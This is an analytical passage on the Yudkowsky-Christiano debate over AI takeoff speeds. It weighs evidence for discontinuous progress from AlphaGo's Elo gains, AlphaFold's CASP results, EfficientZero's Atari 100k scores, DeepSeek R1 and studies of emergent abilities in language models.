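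Hanson was right that a Go program is weak evidence about general ability, and Yudkowsky agreed that AlphaGo Zero was obviously not a general AI. But its success contradicted the idea that the need for accumulated human knowledge would hold AI back, at least in a game where a program can practise against itself. Hanson added that the best evidence on whether broad AI must be complicated would come from broad AI systems. Today's language models are such systems, and they mostly support Yudkowsky's view, because one fairly simple design handles a huge variety of tasks. However, they also learn from an enormous stock of human writing, so human knowledge, which AlphaGo Zero did without, turned out to matter a great deal elsewhere. Hanson's estimate that human-level AI might be centuries away, based on past rates of progress, now looks much too long.

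Evidence against Hanson's view does not necessarily count against Christiano's, since Christiano never argued that AI would need many specialised parts. Yudkowsky tends to treat the two together. In 2021 he wrote that "Takeoff speeds" persuaded the same sort of people who had believed Hanson in 2008 and were then caught unprepared by AlphaGo. Christiano objected that nobody can claim a better track record without having made different predictions. Yudkowsky had admitted in 2017 that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and would have lost money betting against the speed of its progress.

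### Sixteen years of progress in five

Go players commonly measure strength in grades and in handicap stones, which are extra stones that the weaker player places on the board before the game starts. Among amateurs, one grade corresponds to about one handicap stone, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*. Professional grades are much closer together in strength.

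An Elo rating is a number calculated from the results of games. The difference between two players' ratings gives the stronger player's expected share of the wins:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−difference ÷ 400))

A player with a 200-point rating lead should win about three games in four, and one with a 400-point lead should win about ten for every loss. AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185, and AlphaGo Master, a version that had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games, was rated 4,858. With that 327-point lead, AlphaGo Zero should win 87% of games against AlphaGo Master. It won 89 out of 100, though with more thinking time than in the games used to calculate the ratings.

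Christiano did his calculation in a second conversation in September 2021, with Cotra and Yudkowsky. He started from the rate at which Go programs had improved, about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015. By 2012 they had reached the level of a strong amateur. The AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was four or five stones stronger than the programs of about four years earlier, roughly as the trend implied. Christiano put that version within one or two stones of the best humans. On these figures, a program improving by one stone a year from 2012 would have caught up with the best humans between about 2017 and 2019, so AlphaGo was only slightly ahead of the trend when it beat Lee in 2016.

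AlphaGo Zero was stronger by about another eight stones. Christiano put it seven to ten stones ahead of the trend, attributed about three of those to extra computing power, and suggested it was perhaps six years ahead. He also thought DeepMind's way of measuring Elo slightly overstated the margin, so he settled on about five years.

When he repeated the calculation in Elo points, the lead grew. DeepMind's chart put AlphaGo Zero about 3,200 points above the 2012 programs, and he estimated the earlier rate of progress at about 200 points a year:

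3,200 ÷ 200 = 16 years of progress

16 − 5 years that had passed since 2012 = 11 years ahead

He subtracted at least two years for the more powerful hardware the program used during play, which left nine. He also thought that self-play exaggerates the differences between the strongest programs, so he lowered his estimate to between seven and nine years. He later added that his overall best guess was ten years, and agreed that this was "just a lot bigger than 5".

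The deduction for hardware is uncertain. According to computer-go.info, programs at one event in November 2014 ran on laptops with two processor cores, while AlphaGo used 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips against Fan Hui less than a year later. At DeepMind's rate of 230 Elo points per stone, Christiano's earlier figure of three stones is worth about three and a half years. Subtracting that instead of two years would leave a lead of seven and a half years. But hardware cannot explain the later gains in the same way, because AlphaGo Zero needed far fewer chips to play than the version that beat Lee.

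Subtracting the contribution of hardware isolates how much the algorithms improved. An estimate of how badly a forecaster would have been surprised should include that contribution, unless the forecaster could have foreseen that a large company would suddenly spend so much on Go.

Silver and colleagues' published ratings can also be used to divide the 16 years of progress among AlphaGo's successive versions. The first row depends on Christiano's reading of the 3,200-point gap.

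| Step | Elo gain | Years of earlier progress | Years that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 programs to the version that beat Fan Hui, October 2015 | about 1,160 | 5.8 | about 3 |
| To the version that beat Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 595 | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| To AlphaGo Master, January 2017 | 1,119 | 5.6 | 0.8 |
| To AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 327 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

No single step put Go even five years further ahead of its trend, and AI Impacts counts a jump as a discontinuity only if it reaches ten years. The table shows a two-year burst of about 1,000 points a year, roughly five times the earlier rate. But if DeepMind had kept the first three versions secret and published only AlphaGo Zero, the same research would have appeared as a single jump of 11 years. A jump in a public record can therefore reflect when a laboratory published as much as how its research progressed, which matters if outsiders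 can't see the most important prototypes.

The table also suggests that Christiano's first account of the win over Lee understated AlphaGo's progress. By March 2016, AlphaGo was already more than five years ahead as measured by Elo rating, before subtracting anything for hardware. Christiano conceded that AlphaGo had covered more of the gap by then than he had said.

### Was the measure chosen afterwards?

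Yudkowsky distrusted the calculation in handicap stones. He said Elo was the obvious measure, and he worried that somebody had "fiddled" in hindsight until they found a measure that made AlphaGo seem predictable. He asked how chess progress would look if charted in pawn handicaps. Going from a good amateur to a top professional in four years seemed to him an enormous leap. He also wondered whether the programs of 2012 had been as strong as people said, or had been ranked under narrow conditions such as fast games.

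Christiano answered that by "stone" he meant a fixed number of Elo points, equal to one handicap stone among amateurs, and Yudkowsky accepted this. Christiano also pointed out that the chart of the trend dated from 2014, so nobody could have drawn it to make AlphaGo look normal. This is a good answer to the charge of hindsight, but Yudkowsky was right that the choice of measure mattered, since working directly in Elo points roughly doubled Christiano's estimate of the lead.

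Neither measure is reliable over such a large range. Taken literally, a difference of 3,200 Elo points means that the weaker program would win one game in a hundred million. That rate is too low to observe directly, so the 3,200-point figure has to come from a chain of comparisons between programs of intermediate strength. In their first conversation, Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed that Elo becomes hard to interpret far above human level.

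The existence of a trend in 2014 also doesn't show that anyone made a forecast from it. Yudkowsky did not recall anyone in the field announcing, a year before AlphaGo, that programs would soon beat professionals and then the world's best players. He asked whether Christiano had said at the time that AlphaGo would win because it was on trend. Such a prediction would have impressed him and convinced him that AI was more regular than he had found it. Christiano went to look through his old comments about Go, but no such prediction came up in the rest of the conversation.

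Neither side's memory of what people expected is a reliable guide. Yudkowsky recalled that expert forecasters had given AlphaGo a 20% chance of beating Lee and that he had not disagreed. But forecasts on the public sites Good Judgment Open and Metaculus both stood at about 65% shortly before the match, after news of AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui. He may have had another source in mind. The win over Fan Hui was the bigger surprise because few people had seen it coming, and Yudkowsky said most of his shock came from it.

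### How much people had spent on Go

Christiano also gave his usual answer, that too few people had cared about the task. A single programmer had written most of Zen, one of the best earlier Go programs, while DeepMind brought a large team and a large company's computers. He thought such bursts happen when a serious laboratory takes over a problem from individual enthusiasts. By contrast, translation, self-driving cars and image recognition had each been "a long slog".

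Chess offers a partial test, because programmers had competed over it for decades. AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points. The same basic method had put DeepMind thousands of points ahead of the old Go programs. Its lead was modest in the more crowded game, much as Christiano would expect. The comparison is imperfect because strong chess players draw so often that a large difference in skill can produce a small difference in rating, and critics objected to the conditions under which Stockfish played. Yudkowsky also noted that DeepMind was aiming for a simpler, more general program rather than the highest possible chess rating.

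Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo was relevant despite the lack of spending on Go, because he saw it as another strange prototype in a big field, like the Wright Flyer. He pointed out that other companies were investing billions in better software in 2015, but no other team of about fifteen people with a big company's chips was building anything like AlphaGo.

Christiano and Yudkowsky agree on more here than their tone suggests. Christiano said that if AI's ability to improve AI developed the way Go programs did, takeoff would be extremely fast. He also said that his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if spending on AI research jumped from a cumulative total of $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year. On his account, forecasters should watch how suddenly spending rises as well as how large it is.

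Christiano asked what AlphaGo Zero was supposed to be evidence "for what over what". To illustrate with invented probabilities, suppose fast-takeoff proponents gave a 30% chance that a rich newcomer to a neglected game would gain a ten-year lead. If slow-takeoff proponents gave it 20%, because such gains are easy where nobody has spent much, the likelihood ratio is 1.5 and Go provides about 0.6 bits of evidence for fast takeoff. If they should instead have treated Go like any other important technology and assigned the lead only 5%, the ratio is 6 and Go provides about 2.6 bits, so the dispute over spending changes the strength of the evidence by two bits.

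The lower figure is closer to the truth. Christiano's rule about neglected fields was a natural part of his economic argument, and chess gives it some independent support. People also talk about Go because it was a surprise, and rarely mention the many tasks on which AI improved slowly during the same years.

### AlphaFold and the protein contests

Proteins are chains of small molecules called amino acids, and what a protein does depends largely on the shape its chain folds into. Determining that shape by experiment may take months or years. Since 1994 researchers have held a contest every two years, called CASP, to test how well they can predict a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids alone. The organisers use proteins whose shapes laboratories have recently worked out but not yet published. They score each prediction from 0 to 100, according to how much of the chain it puts close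 to the right place, and a score of about 90 is roughly as accurate as an experiment.

Protein folding is a better test than Go in some respects, because the measure was fixed long before DeepMind entered and the competitors could not see the answers. In the hardest category, where no similar protein could serve as a template, the best team's median score stayed at roughly 30 to 40 from 2006 to 2016. AlphaFold, DeepMind's first entry, scored just under 60 in 2018. AlphaFold 2, a redesigned system, scored 87 in 2020, and its median across all categories was 92.

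The earlier trend was nearly flat, so dividing by its slope would give an absurdly large jump. Even if we generously assume that scores had been rising by one point a year, the 2018 result was about 17 years ahead of trend, and the 2020 result was a further 26 years ahead of the 2018 one. Both jumps exceed AI Impacts' ten-year cut-off. These figures are rough, because the proteins differ in difficulty from one contest to the next and other teams were also improving quickly by 2018. But AlphaFold 2 still looks like a clearer discontinuity than anything in the Go record.

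Yudkowsky counted AlphaFold 2 as a jump because it did far better than specialists expected, even after the first AlphaFold had shocked them, and because he believed only DeepMind knew how to combine so many existing ideas into a working system of that complexity. He used the two versions to illustrate his argument about precursors, since the first foreshadowed the second but only the second was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding a protein's shape. He also thought AlphaFold 2 refuted the expectation that somebody else would have built a system 90% as good beforehand.

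The contest results support him on that last point. DeepMind measured AlphaFold 2's typical error along the protein's backbone at 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next-best team's was 2.8. The lead was brief, however. DeepMind outlined its approach at the contest, and by the summer of 2021 a group at the University of Washington had published a system that came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy.

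It is less clear whether protein folding was a crowded field. Around a hundred groups entered each contest, and the problem had been famous for decades, so it was not neglected in the way computer Go was. But most of the entrants were small university teams, and none could match DeepMind's engineers and computers. AlphaFold 2 is a serious counterexample to Christiano's expectation if a crowded field is one with many capable people, but the case resembles Go if the field must have many well-funded teams.

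Christiano instead questioned the economic importance of AlphaFold 2. "I have no idea what AlphaFold 2 is good for," he told Yudkowsky, and guessed that its value was "pretty small". He would be surprised if research produced something worth far more than it cost, but a tenfold return would not surprise him in a case that people had picked out because it worked well.

The guess was wrong as a judgement about science. In 2022, DeepMind and its partners released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, nearly all those known, and made them free to use. Two of AlphaFold's creators, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. By late 2025, more than three million researchers had used AlphaFold, by DeepMind's count.

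The income has been much smaller. Isomorphic Labs, which DeepMind's parent set up to design drugs with such tools, signed agreements with Eli Lilly and Novartis in 2024 for $82.5 million upfront and up to about $3 billion if the drugs succeed. The parent's revenue that year was about $350 billion. But income is a poor measure of something its makers give away, and Yudkowsky had warned in the same conversation that a company can earn much less than the value it creates. New drugs commonly take ten years or more to reach patients, so few of the medical benefits could have appeared by 2026.

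AlphaFold 2 may even count against Christiano by his own test. Suppose AlphaFold cost $100 million to develop, which is a guess. A tenfold return would be $1 billion, or an average of about $330 in saved time and experiments for each of three million researchers. A single protein structure can take months of laboratory work, so the true figure could well be several times higher. That would make AlphaFold 2 a surprisingly good investment, though still far too small to show up in the growth of the world economy.

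The lack of a visible economic effect does little to distinguish the two views, because Yudkowsky did not expect one either. The jump in accuracy is better evidence for him, because a whole scientific field had been trying to improve on that measure. It is weaker evidence against Christiano's claim about the technologies that attract the most money, because protein folding was not one of them in 2020.

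## EfficientZero, the 2021 result offered as a refutation

In November 2021 Yudkowsky cited EfficientZero, a program built by a team led from Tsinghua University that learned to play Atari video games from about two hours of play per game. He considered this line of research the main route to AGI, and wrote that the result, if real, was "straight-up falsifying Paul's view as applied to modern-day AI". Paul Christiano disagreed, and in the argument that followed he gave his clearest statement of what would count as evidence against his view.

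### Learning a game in two hours

EfficientZero uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards such as points. Such programs usually need a huge amount of practice. DQN, an early Atari-playing program from DeepMind, trained on 200 million frames of each game, or about 925 hours of play. The Atari 100k benchmark allows a program only 100,000 moves in each of 26 games. Each move lasts four frames, so the limit is 400,000 frames, not 100,000 as Yudkowsky wrote.

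The design comes from MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, which has to work out a game's rules for itself. MuZero compresses the screen into a list of numbers called a state, predicts the state and reward that would follow each possible move, and searches through these possibilities before acting. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, describe three changes to it:

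- MuZero learns to predict from rewards, estimates of future rewards and the results of its own searches, which teach it little about what the next screen will contain. EfficientZero also compares each predicted state with the one it computes from the actual next screen, so every move supplies hundreds of numbers to learn from.
- It is hard to predict exactly when a reward will arrive. In Pong, anyone can see that a motionless player is going to miss the ball, but not on which frame the point will be lost. EfficientZero predicts the total reward over the next several moves instead.
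- A program with little data has to reuse records of games it played when it was worse. EfficientZero takes fewer rewards from its older records and runs a fresh search to estimate the rest.

The first change did the most. When the researchers removed it, the program's average score fell by more than half.

The benchmark puts every game on a common scale, where 0 is random play and 1 is the score of a human who has practised for two hours:

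score = (program − random) ÷ (human − random)

| Program | Mean over 26 games | Median |
|---|---|---|
| SimPLe, 2019 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| MuZero, limited to the same data | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| SPR, 2020 (the previous state of the art) | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| EfficientZero, 2021 | 1.94 | 1.09 |

No earlier program had beaten the human players on both mean and median score with so little practice. The mean makes the improvement look broader than it was. EfficientZero scored 14 times the human level at Breakout, and Breakout and Demon Attack together account for nearly two-thirds of its lead over SPR in mean score. SPR did better on nine of the 26 games. But the median, which a few very high scores cannot move much, also rose to 2.6 times its previous value.

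### Nearly three times the score, or a quarter of the data

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind who joined the conversation, first took the paper to mean that EfficientZero scored 1.7 or 1.8 times as high as SPR. He then noticed that "180% better" means 2.8 times as high, which he thought was a bigger deal but still not crazy. The 2.8 figure was the median in the paper's first version, and the researchers later revised it to 2.6.

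Yudkowsky considered the 2.8 figure nearly meaningless. He wanted to know how much more data the previous best program would have needed to reach the same score, and Christiano agreed that this was the natural measure. The two figures can be very different. Getting 2.8 times the score takes 2.8 times the data if a program's score rises in proportion to its data, but nearly eight times if the score rises with the square root of the data. If the score has levelled off, no amount of data will be enough. Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, gives another reason to prefer the data measure: nobody knows whether twice the score means playing twice as well.

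The "quarter of the data" figure comes from a rough estimate by the writer Gwern Branwen, who guessed that MuZero would have needed about four times as much data to match EfficientZero. He assumed that scores were still rising in a straight line and divided EfficientZero's 190% of human level by MuZero's 50%. MuZero was not the previous state of the art, and the same calculation for SPR gives a factor of only 2.8. But Shah pointed out that Atari learning curves often level off, which would make the true factor larger, and Christiano suspected that it was above four. Yudkowsky had emailed one of the researchers to ask but had received no reply.

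Dorner studied how much data programs needed to reach a fixed score on Atari games, and found that their efficiency had doubled every 10 to 18 months. The guessed fourfold gain is two doublings, or 20 to 36 months of progress. EfficientZero came out about 16 months after SPR, which puts it between four and 20 months ahead of trend. Even a tenfold gain, the largest that Yudkowsky mentioned, would have put it less than four years ahead. Dorner's trend comes from a larger set of games and much longer training, so it may not apply exactly to EfficientZero. In a forum discussion, Dorner judged the result a bit more than he would have expected that year, but not extremely off trend.

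None of these figures comes near AI Impacts' ten-year cut-off for a discontinuity, but that cut-off is very lenient in a field that moves this fast. If efficiency doubles every year, a ten-year jump is a thousandfold gain, and a jump a tenth that size would still astonish people working on the problem.

### Whether a 10% event can refute a view

Christiano first answered that the result did not falsify his view, and that he would happily state predictions about future benchmarks. Yudkowsky complained that Christiano rarely said how real events fitted that view. He argued that if EfficientZero was a huge jump, Christiano's view had to "either defy or excuse" it.

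The next day Christiano replied that his view assigned probabilities and did not rule out such a jump. He guessed that data efficiency on this task had improved about fourfold in one year, twofold in the next and then fourfold again, which he did not find startling. The published scores partly support him. SimPLe, SPR and EfficientZero came out about 16 months apart. The median score rose by a factor of 2.9 from SimPLe to SPR and 2.6 from SPR to EfficientZero, but the mean rose by a factor of 1.6 and then 2.8, so progress sped up by that measure.

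Christiano also argued that hardly anyone was working on the benchmark. A small academic group had set the previous record, and DeepMind had not designed MuZero for such small amounts of data. SPR already predicted future states in much the way EfficientZero did, but without MuZero's search. He thought "stapling together" SPR and MuZero would have beaten the record easily, and that academics had not done it because MuZero's search was hard to reimplement.

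Some of Dorner's findings support the charge of neglect. Two of the best 2019 results with little data came essentially from running Rainbow, a 2017 algorithm, with different settings. Researchers missed those gains for two years because few were looking for them. But DeepMind seems to have been interested in data efficiency by 2021. In the same week as EfficientZero, DeepMind researchers published a version of MuZero with a similar prediction step. Gwern estimated that this version was about five times as data-efficient as the original on another set of games. Since the two groups reached a similar idea at almost the same time, neither was likely to have been far ahead of the field.

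Christiano said EfficientZero would have surprised him more if DeepMind had made a similar effort in 2020 without significant progress. He might then have given a new project of similar size only a 10–20% chance of making big progress. He thought the actual result was more than 10% likely, but even a 10% event could not settle the disagreement. Yudkowsky would have to show that he had given such events a higher probability than Christiano had, without giving ordinary outcomes too low a probability.

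If a jump like this had a 20% probability under Yudkowsky's view and 10% under Christiano's, EfficientZero would be one bit of evidence for Yudkowsky, and six comparable benchmarks that went a year without a jump would cancel it. Christiano accepted that if Yudkowsky's expectations were slightly more spread out than his own, the result was "definitely evidence" for Yudkowsky. About one bit is a reasonable estimate, which is far too little to falsify Christiano's view.

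Yudkowsky reasonably replied that if Christiano could discount EfficientZero because nobody made money from it, he should get little credit for smooth progress on other tasks that weren't highly profitable. Those tasks accounted for most of the records on a graph of AI progress that Yudkowsky had called an "iota of evidence" for Christiano two weeks earlier. Christiano answered only that most things people work on a lot improve gradually. That claim does cover unprofitable benchmarks that many people work on, so he can take some credit for smooth progress on those, but not on benchmarks as neglected as the one EfficientZero was tested on.

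*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) raised the mean score on the benchmark to 2.43 and the median to 1.29, gains of 25% and 18% in more than two years. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) still listed it as the state of the art. So the 2021 jump did not begin a period of faster progress, whereas jumps in AI Impacts' survey often did.

### What would seriously challenge Christiano's view

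Richard Ngo then raised the field's neglect, observing that DeepMind regarded both data efficiency and games as steps towards AGI. He argued that if people aiming directly at AGI had left such an easy gain alone, that counted against the idea that their efforts make progress smooth. Christiano replied that learning an Atari game in two hours was not very interesting even as a test of data efficiency, and gave a 50% chance that DeepMind felt the same. Ngo asked why, in that case, DeepMind had put so much work into Atari. Christiano counted only two DeepMind blog posts about Atari in four years.

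Yudkowsky argued more generally that if a neglected area could produce a large jump in 2021, the work that leads to AGI might also come from an area that few people had worked on since some prototype two years earlier. He asked whether Christiano's view depended on AGI coming from mainstream, profitable work rather than from "a weird corner". Christiano said, "Something like that is definitely a load-bearing assumption."

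He then ordered five fields from least to most crowded: data-efficient Atari, language modelling in 2016, computer vision in 2014, language modelling in 2021 and computer vision in 2021. He expected any field close to transformative AI to be far more crowded than all of these. By his estimate, data-efficient Atari research was at least a thousand times more neglected than such a field would be, and even language modelling in 2021 was thousands of times smaller than the semiconductor industry. A new method need not be the most profitable way to do anything at first, but he expected it to attract many excited investors if it came within a factor of four of the best on tasks people cared about.

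Yudkowsky asked what would seriously challenge this view before transformative AI was obviously imminent. Christiano answered "big AI applications achieved by clever insights in domains that aren't crowded", and added that they should put numbers on "big" and "crowded". Such a case would falsify his view if it occurred very close to transformative AI, and a single example at a scale a few orders of magnitude smaller would seriously challenge it.

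As an example, he said he would be "actually for real surprised" if the EfficientZero paper turned out to be a crucial ingredient in making reinforcement learning work for robots. He bet that it would not, because larger teams at laboratories with more than $100 million in funding were already working on robotics. He has been right so far. Wang and colleagues extended the method to simulated robots, but the best-known robotics programmes since then have mostly trained large vision-and-language models on human demonstrations.

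Events since 2021 have also gone against Yudkowsky's belief that this line of research was the central route to AGI. The most capable and profitable systems since then have been language models, which come from one of the most crowded fields in technology. Reinforcement learning has become an important part of their training, but the companies that added it were already spending billions of dollars on language models.

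The criterion was still hard to apply in advance. Yudkowsky asked how surprised Christiano would be if one company released really good machine translation in 2022 and sold a lot of it before others caught up. Christiano said he would first have to learn how many people at Google worked on translation and how much money it made. It seemed quite plausible to him that ten competent people could significantly outperform Google Translate. These answers are reasonable, but they didn't give Yudkowsky a specific event that would test Christiano's view. He said that whenever he tried to name one, he heard that the present world was too unlike the conditions Christiano's view was about.

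### Redrawing the boundary of a field

In a comment on the published conversation between Christiano and Yudkowsky, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy argued that the crowded-field rule could be used to explain away any jump, because it doesn't specify how broadly to define a field. When a start-up beats a large company, a defender of the rule can say that the start-up was the only one working on that particular problem, even though the software industry around it was crowded. Similarly, if a small group invented a "Technology X" and built transformative AI with it, a defender could afterwards grant that AI was a crowded field but say that Technology X was not.

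Christiano's best answer was to define the field by the task, not the method. He said he would be surprised if an uncrowded technology rapidly overtook the state of the art on a task people cared about a lot, even one as broad as making money. This definition rules out Technology X as an excuse, because companies already pay trillions of dollars for the work transformative AI would do. It would also put the Wright brothers in the crowded field of transport, where their first aeroplane was well short of the state of the art.

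He also explained why he expected such cases to be rare. New methods usually start out worse than the old ones and improve faster. In a small field nobody notices until the new method wins, but in a big one investors usually start spending heavily on the new method well before then, so anyone can see it catching up. Another commenter who shared this view thought an outsider could pick the winning technology at least three years before it produced transformative AI.

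A critic replied that investors in horses in the late 1800s could have reasoned the same way. The first cars were poor and attracted little money, which left more room for sudden improvement once investment increased. Christiano thought cars had replaced horses slowly, after many bad cars, and was happy for AI to replace human labour in the same way.

Several readers tried to make the rule measurable. One suggested looking at all start-ups, not only the winners. If start-ups as a group returned 100% while the rest of the economy returned 5%, something would be wrong with Christiano's view, but an average return of 10% would look like an ordinary reward for risk. When someone asked about the invention of algorithms, Christiano guessed that big jumps supply about 10% of the progress on problems people care about, counting progress in multiples, and smooth improvement the other 90%. He found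 it implausible that more than 30% of progress came from outsiders who leapt over the competition. His 10% guess is close to AI Impacts' figure of 14% for large jumps in technology.

Kosoy was not satisfied, and these answers don't resolve two of her objections. The first is that a few inventions have far more impact than all the others, so a small share of progress could include the only jump that matters. The second is that Christiano assumes crowds make progress smooth, but smooth progress may also attract crowds, because people join a field when it offers plenty of modest, reliable gains. In that case, the crowd in AI today is evidence that current methods improve steadily, but much weaker evidence about whether a different method remains to be found.

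Defining the field by its task therefore answers the objection that no jump could ever count, as long as people choose the task beforehand. But it does not show that a jump is unlikely.

### Two later outsiders

In October 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at a Samsung laboratory in Montreal, published the Tiny Recursive Model, which repeatedly revises its answer. It has only seven million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), while large language models have hundreds of billions. It solved 45% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, a test in which the solver has to infer a visual rule from a few examples. Several large language models of the time, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored lower. Like EfficientZero, it meets half of Christiano's criterion. It is a clever insight from an uncrowded area, but it handles only the kinds of puzzle it was trained on and is not a big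 application.

DeepSeek's R1 is the more famous case. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund and had perhaps 200 employees, released R1 in January 2025. The model reasons at length before answering, and it roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek said the final training run for the underlying model, V3, cost $5.6 million, and it charged users less than a twentieth of OpenAI's price. Its app topped Apple's American download chart, and on 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value.

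The application was certainly big, but the field was as crowded as any in technology. Four American companies had spent more than $200 billion on capital projects in 2024, much of it for AI. OpenAI had previewed o1 four months before R1 came out, and Moonshot, another Chinese company, announced a similar model the same week as R1. DeepSeek itself had substantial resources, since its parent fund had bought about 10,000 advanced chips years earlier. The $5.6 million figure left out research, staff and failed experiments.

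R1 did not put the state of the art ahead of its trend either, because it only caught up with the leader. The best argument for a jump is V3's low cost. Dario Amodei, who runs DeepSeek's competitor Anthropic, argued that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was already falling about fourfold a year, and that V3 was roughly as good as American models seven to ten months older. On those figures, V3's cost was close to the trend. Amodei had an interest in playing down a rival, but even if he understated V3's cost advantage by a factor of two, V3 would have been only about six months ahead of the trend.

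By the task-based definition, R1 does not meet Christiano's criterion. Someone could still present it as a jump by counting only cheap reasoning models from small companies, where DeepSeek had little competition, but Kosoy objected to the same move when the other side made it. The fall in Nvidia's shares suggests that many investors had not expected R1, which is evidence against the claim that AI progress is predictable, but not against the claim that it is continuous.

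## Language models that seem to gain skills suddenly

Language models learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. OpenAI's GPT-2 came out in 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3 followed about fifteen months later with 175 billion. After seeing a few examples, GPT-3 could translate, answer trivia questions and do short sums, most of which GPT-2 did badly or not at all. In 2021 Yudkowsky observed that one could see this step as a whole set of abilities appearing at once. Christiano held that transformers and larger models barely show up as jumps on a graph of quality against time.

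Yudkowsky asked how anyone would measure the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and whether the measure would capture the change in kind many people felt. Christiano preferred to discuss a particular application, and pointed out that OpenAI had spent about 100 times more on GPT-3 than on GPT-2. GPT-3 cost a few million dollars to train, so another hundredfold increase would cost several hundred million and one more would cost tens of billions. Companies can't keep repeating that step every fifteen months, so on Christiano's view, jumps that come from sudden spending should become rarer. But if abilities appear suddenly at particular model sizes, they could still do so while spending grows steadily.

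### Abilities that appear at a certain size

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of apparent cases. It defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extending the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. Its graphs plot performance against training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In a typical graph, the score stays close to what guessing would achieve across a wide range of compute, then climbs well above it.

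For example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on three-digit sums, and all but the 175-billion version scored close to zero on four- and five-digit sums. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

In one case, flat scores were a poor guide to what more compute would achieve. Word in Context tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example. OpenAI's researchers suspected that the model's design was the problem and suggested training a different kind of model of similar size. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same general design as GPT-3 and about eight times as much training compute.

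These graphs can make a climb look more sudden than it was. Developers trained only a handful of sizes, and GPT-3's two largest versions differ about thirteenfold in compute. The horizontal axis also shows compute rather than time. A developer that quadruples its compute every year needs nearly two years to cross a thirteenfold gap, so someone who tested its models every month during that period might see steady improvement.

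The model size at which an ability appears can also change as developers learn to train models better. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while two older models, with 137 and 175 billion, did not. They suggest better training data and design changes as possible reasons. A size threshold is therefore a poor guide to when an ability will arrive.

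### Ten steps and one mark

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps come from the scoring rule. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a marker gives credit only if all ten are right. If a mistake at one step makes a mistake at the next no more or less likely, then:

chance that the whole answer is right = (chance of getting each step right)^10

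| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of steps right | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |

The model improves more between the first two rows than between the last two, but nearly all of the gain in complete answers comes at the end. A small test makes the change look even more sudden. A model that solves one problem in a thousand has about an 82% chance of scoring zero on a test of 200 problems, so a researcher would probably record no ability.

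Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on four models from the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they required the whole answer to be right, accuracy on the longer answers rose abruptly with model size. When they counted how many tokens needed correcting, scores for the same answers improved smoothly. They also wrote more test questions and found that even the smallest model did slightly better than chance.

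They then turned to BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests and the source of many of the claimed cases. Over 92% of the abilities researchers had labelled emergent there appeared under one of two scoring rules. One requires an exact match with the right answer, and the other gives full marks on a multiple-choice question if the model assigns the right option a higher probability than any other. The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-Bench results use these two rules, since popular rules will account for most results of any kind. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps on multiple-choice questions disappeared when they scored the probabilities the models assigned to the options.

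Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated the criticism. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that models assigned increasing probability to the right answers well before their scores began to rise. But they could not tell from this at what model size the scores would rise. A smooth measure found afterwards supports the claim that progress is continuous, but gives much weaker support to the claim that it is predictable.

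The word "mirage" also understates the jump. Someone who needs a ten-step tax calculation cannot use one with eight correct steps unless they find and fix the other two, which may take as long as doing the whole calculation. For this person, the all-or-nothing score is the right measure, and the program goes from useless to useful while the underlying skill improves modestly. Yudkowsky's argument about precursors depends on this kind of gap between a technology and its effects.

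### Jumps that survive a change of score

Some abruptness remains under gentler scoring. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by their loss, which rises as a model gives less probability to the token that actually comes next. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mix of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 sets of questions during training. Models with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size.

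On eight of the sets, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, made up of exams and mathematical word problems, all three models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2. At that loss, a model typically gives the right next token a probability of about 11%. Du and colleagues rescored the two sets of exams by the probability the models gave the right option, as Schaeffer and colleagues would recommend, and the threshold remained.

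Past the threshold, though, scores climbed gradually as loss fell. In the terms used for the land speed record, this is a change of slope without a one-off jump. It is evidence against forecasts that extend the flat part of the line, but it doesn't contradict Christiano's claim about continuity.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at the same time, including the vocabulary and word length of a model's output. The researchers take this as a sign that the model reorganises itself internally, although small models may not be a good guide to large ones.

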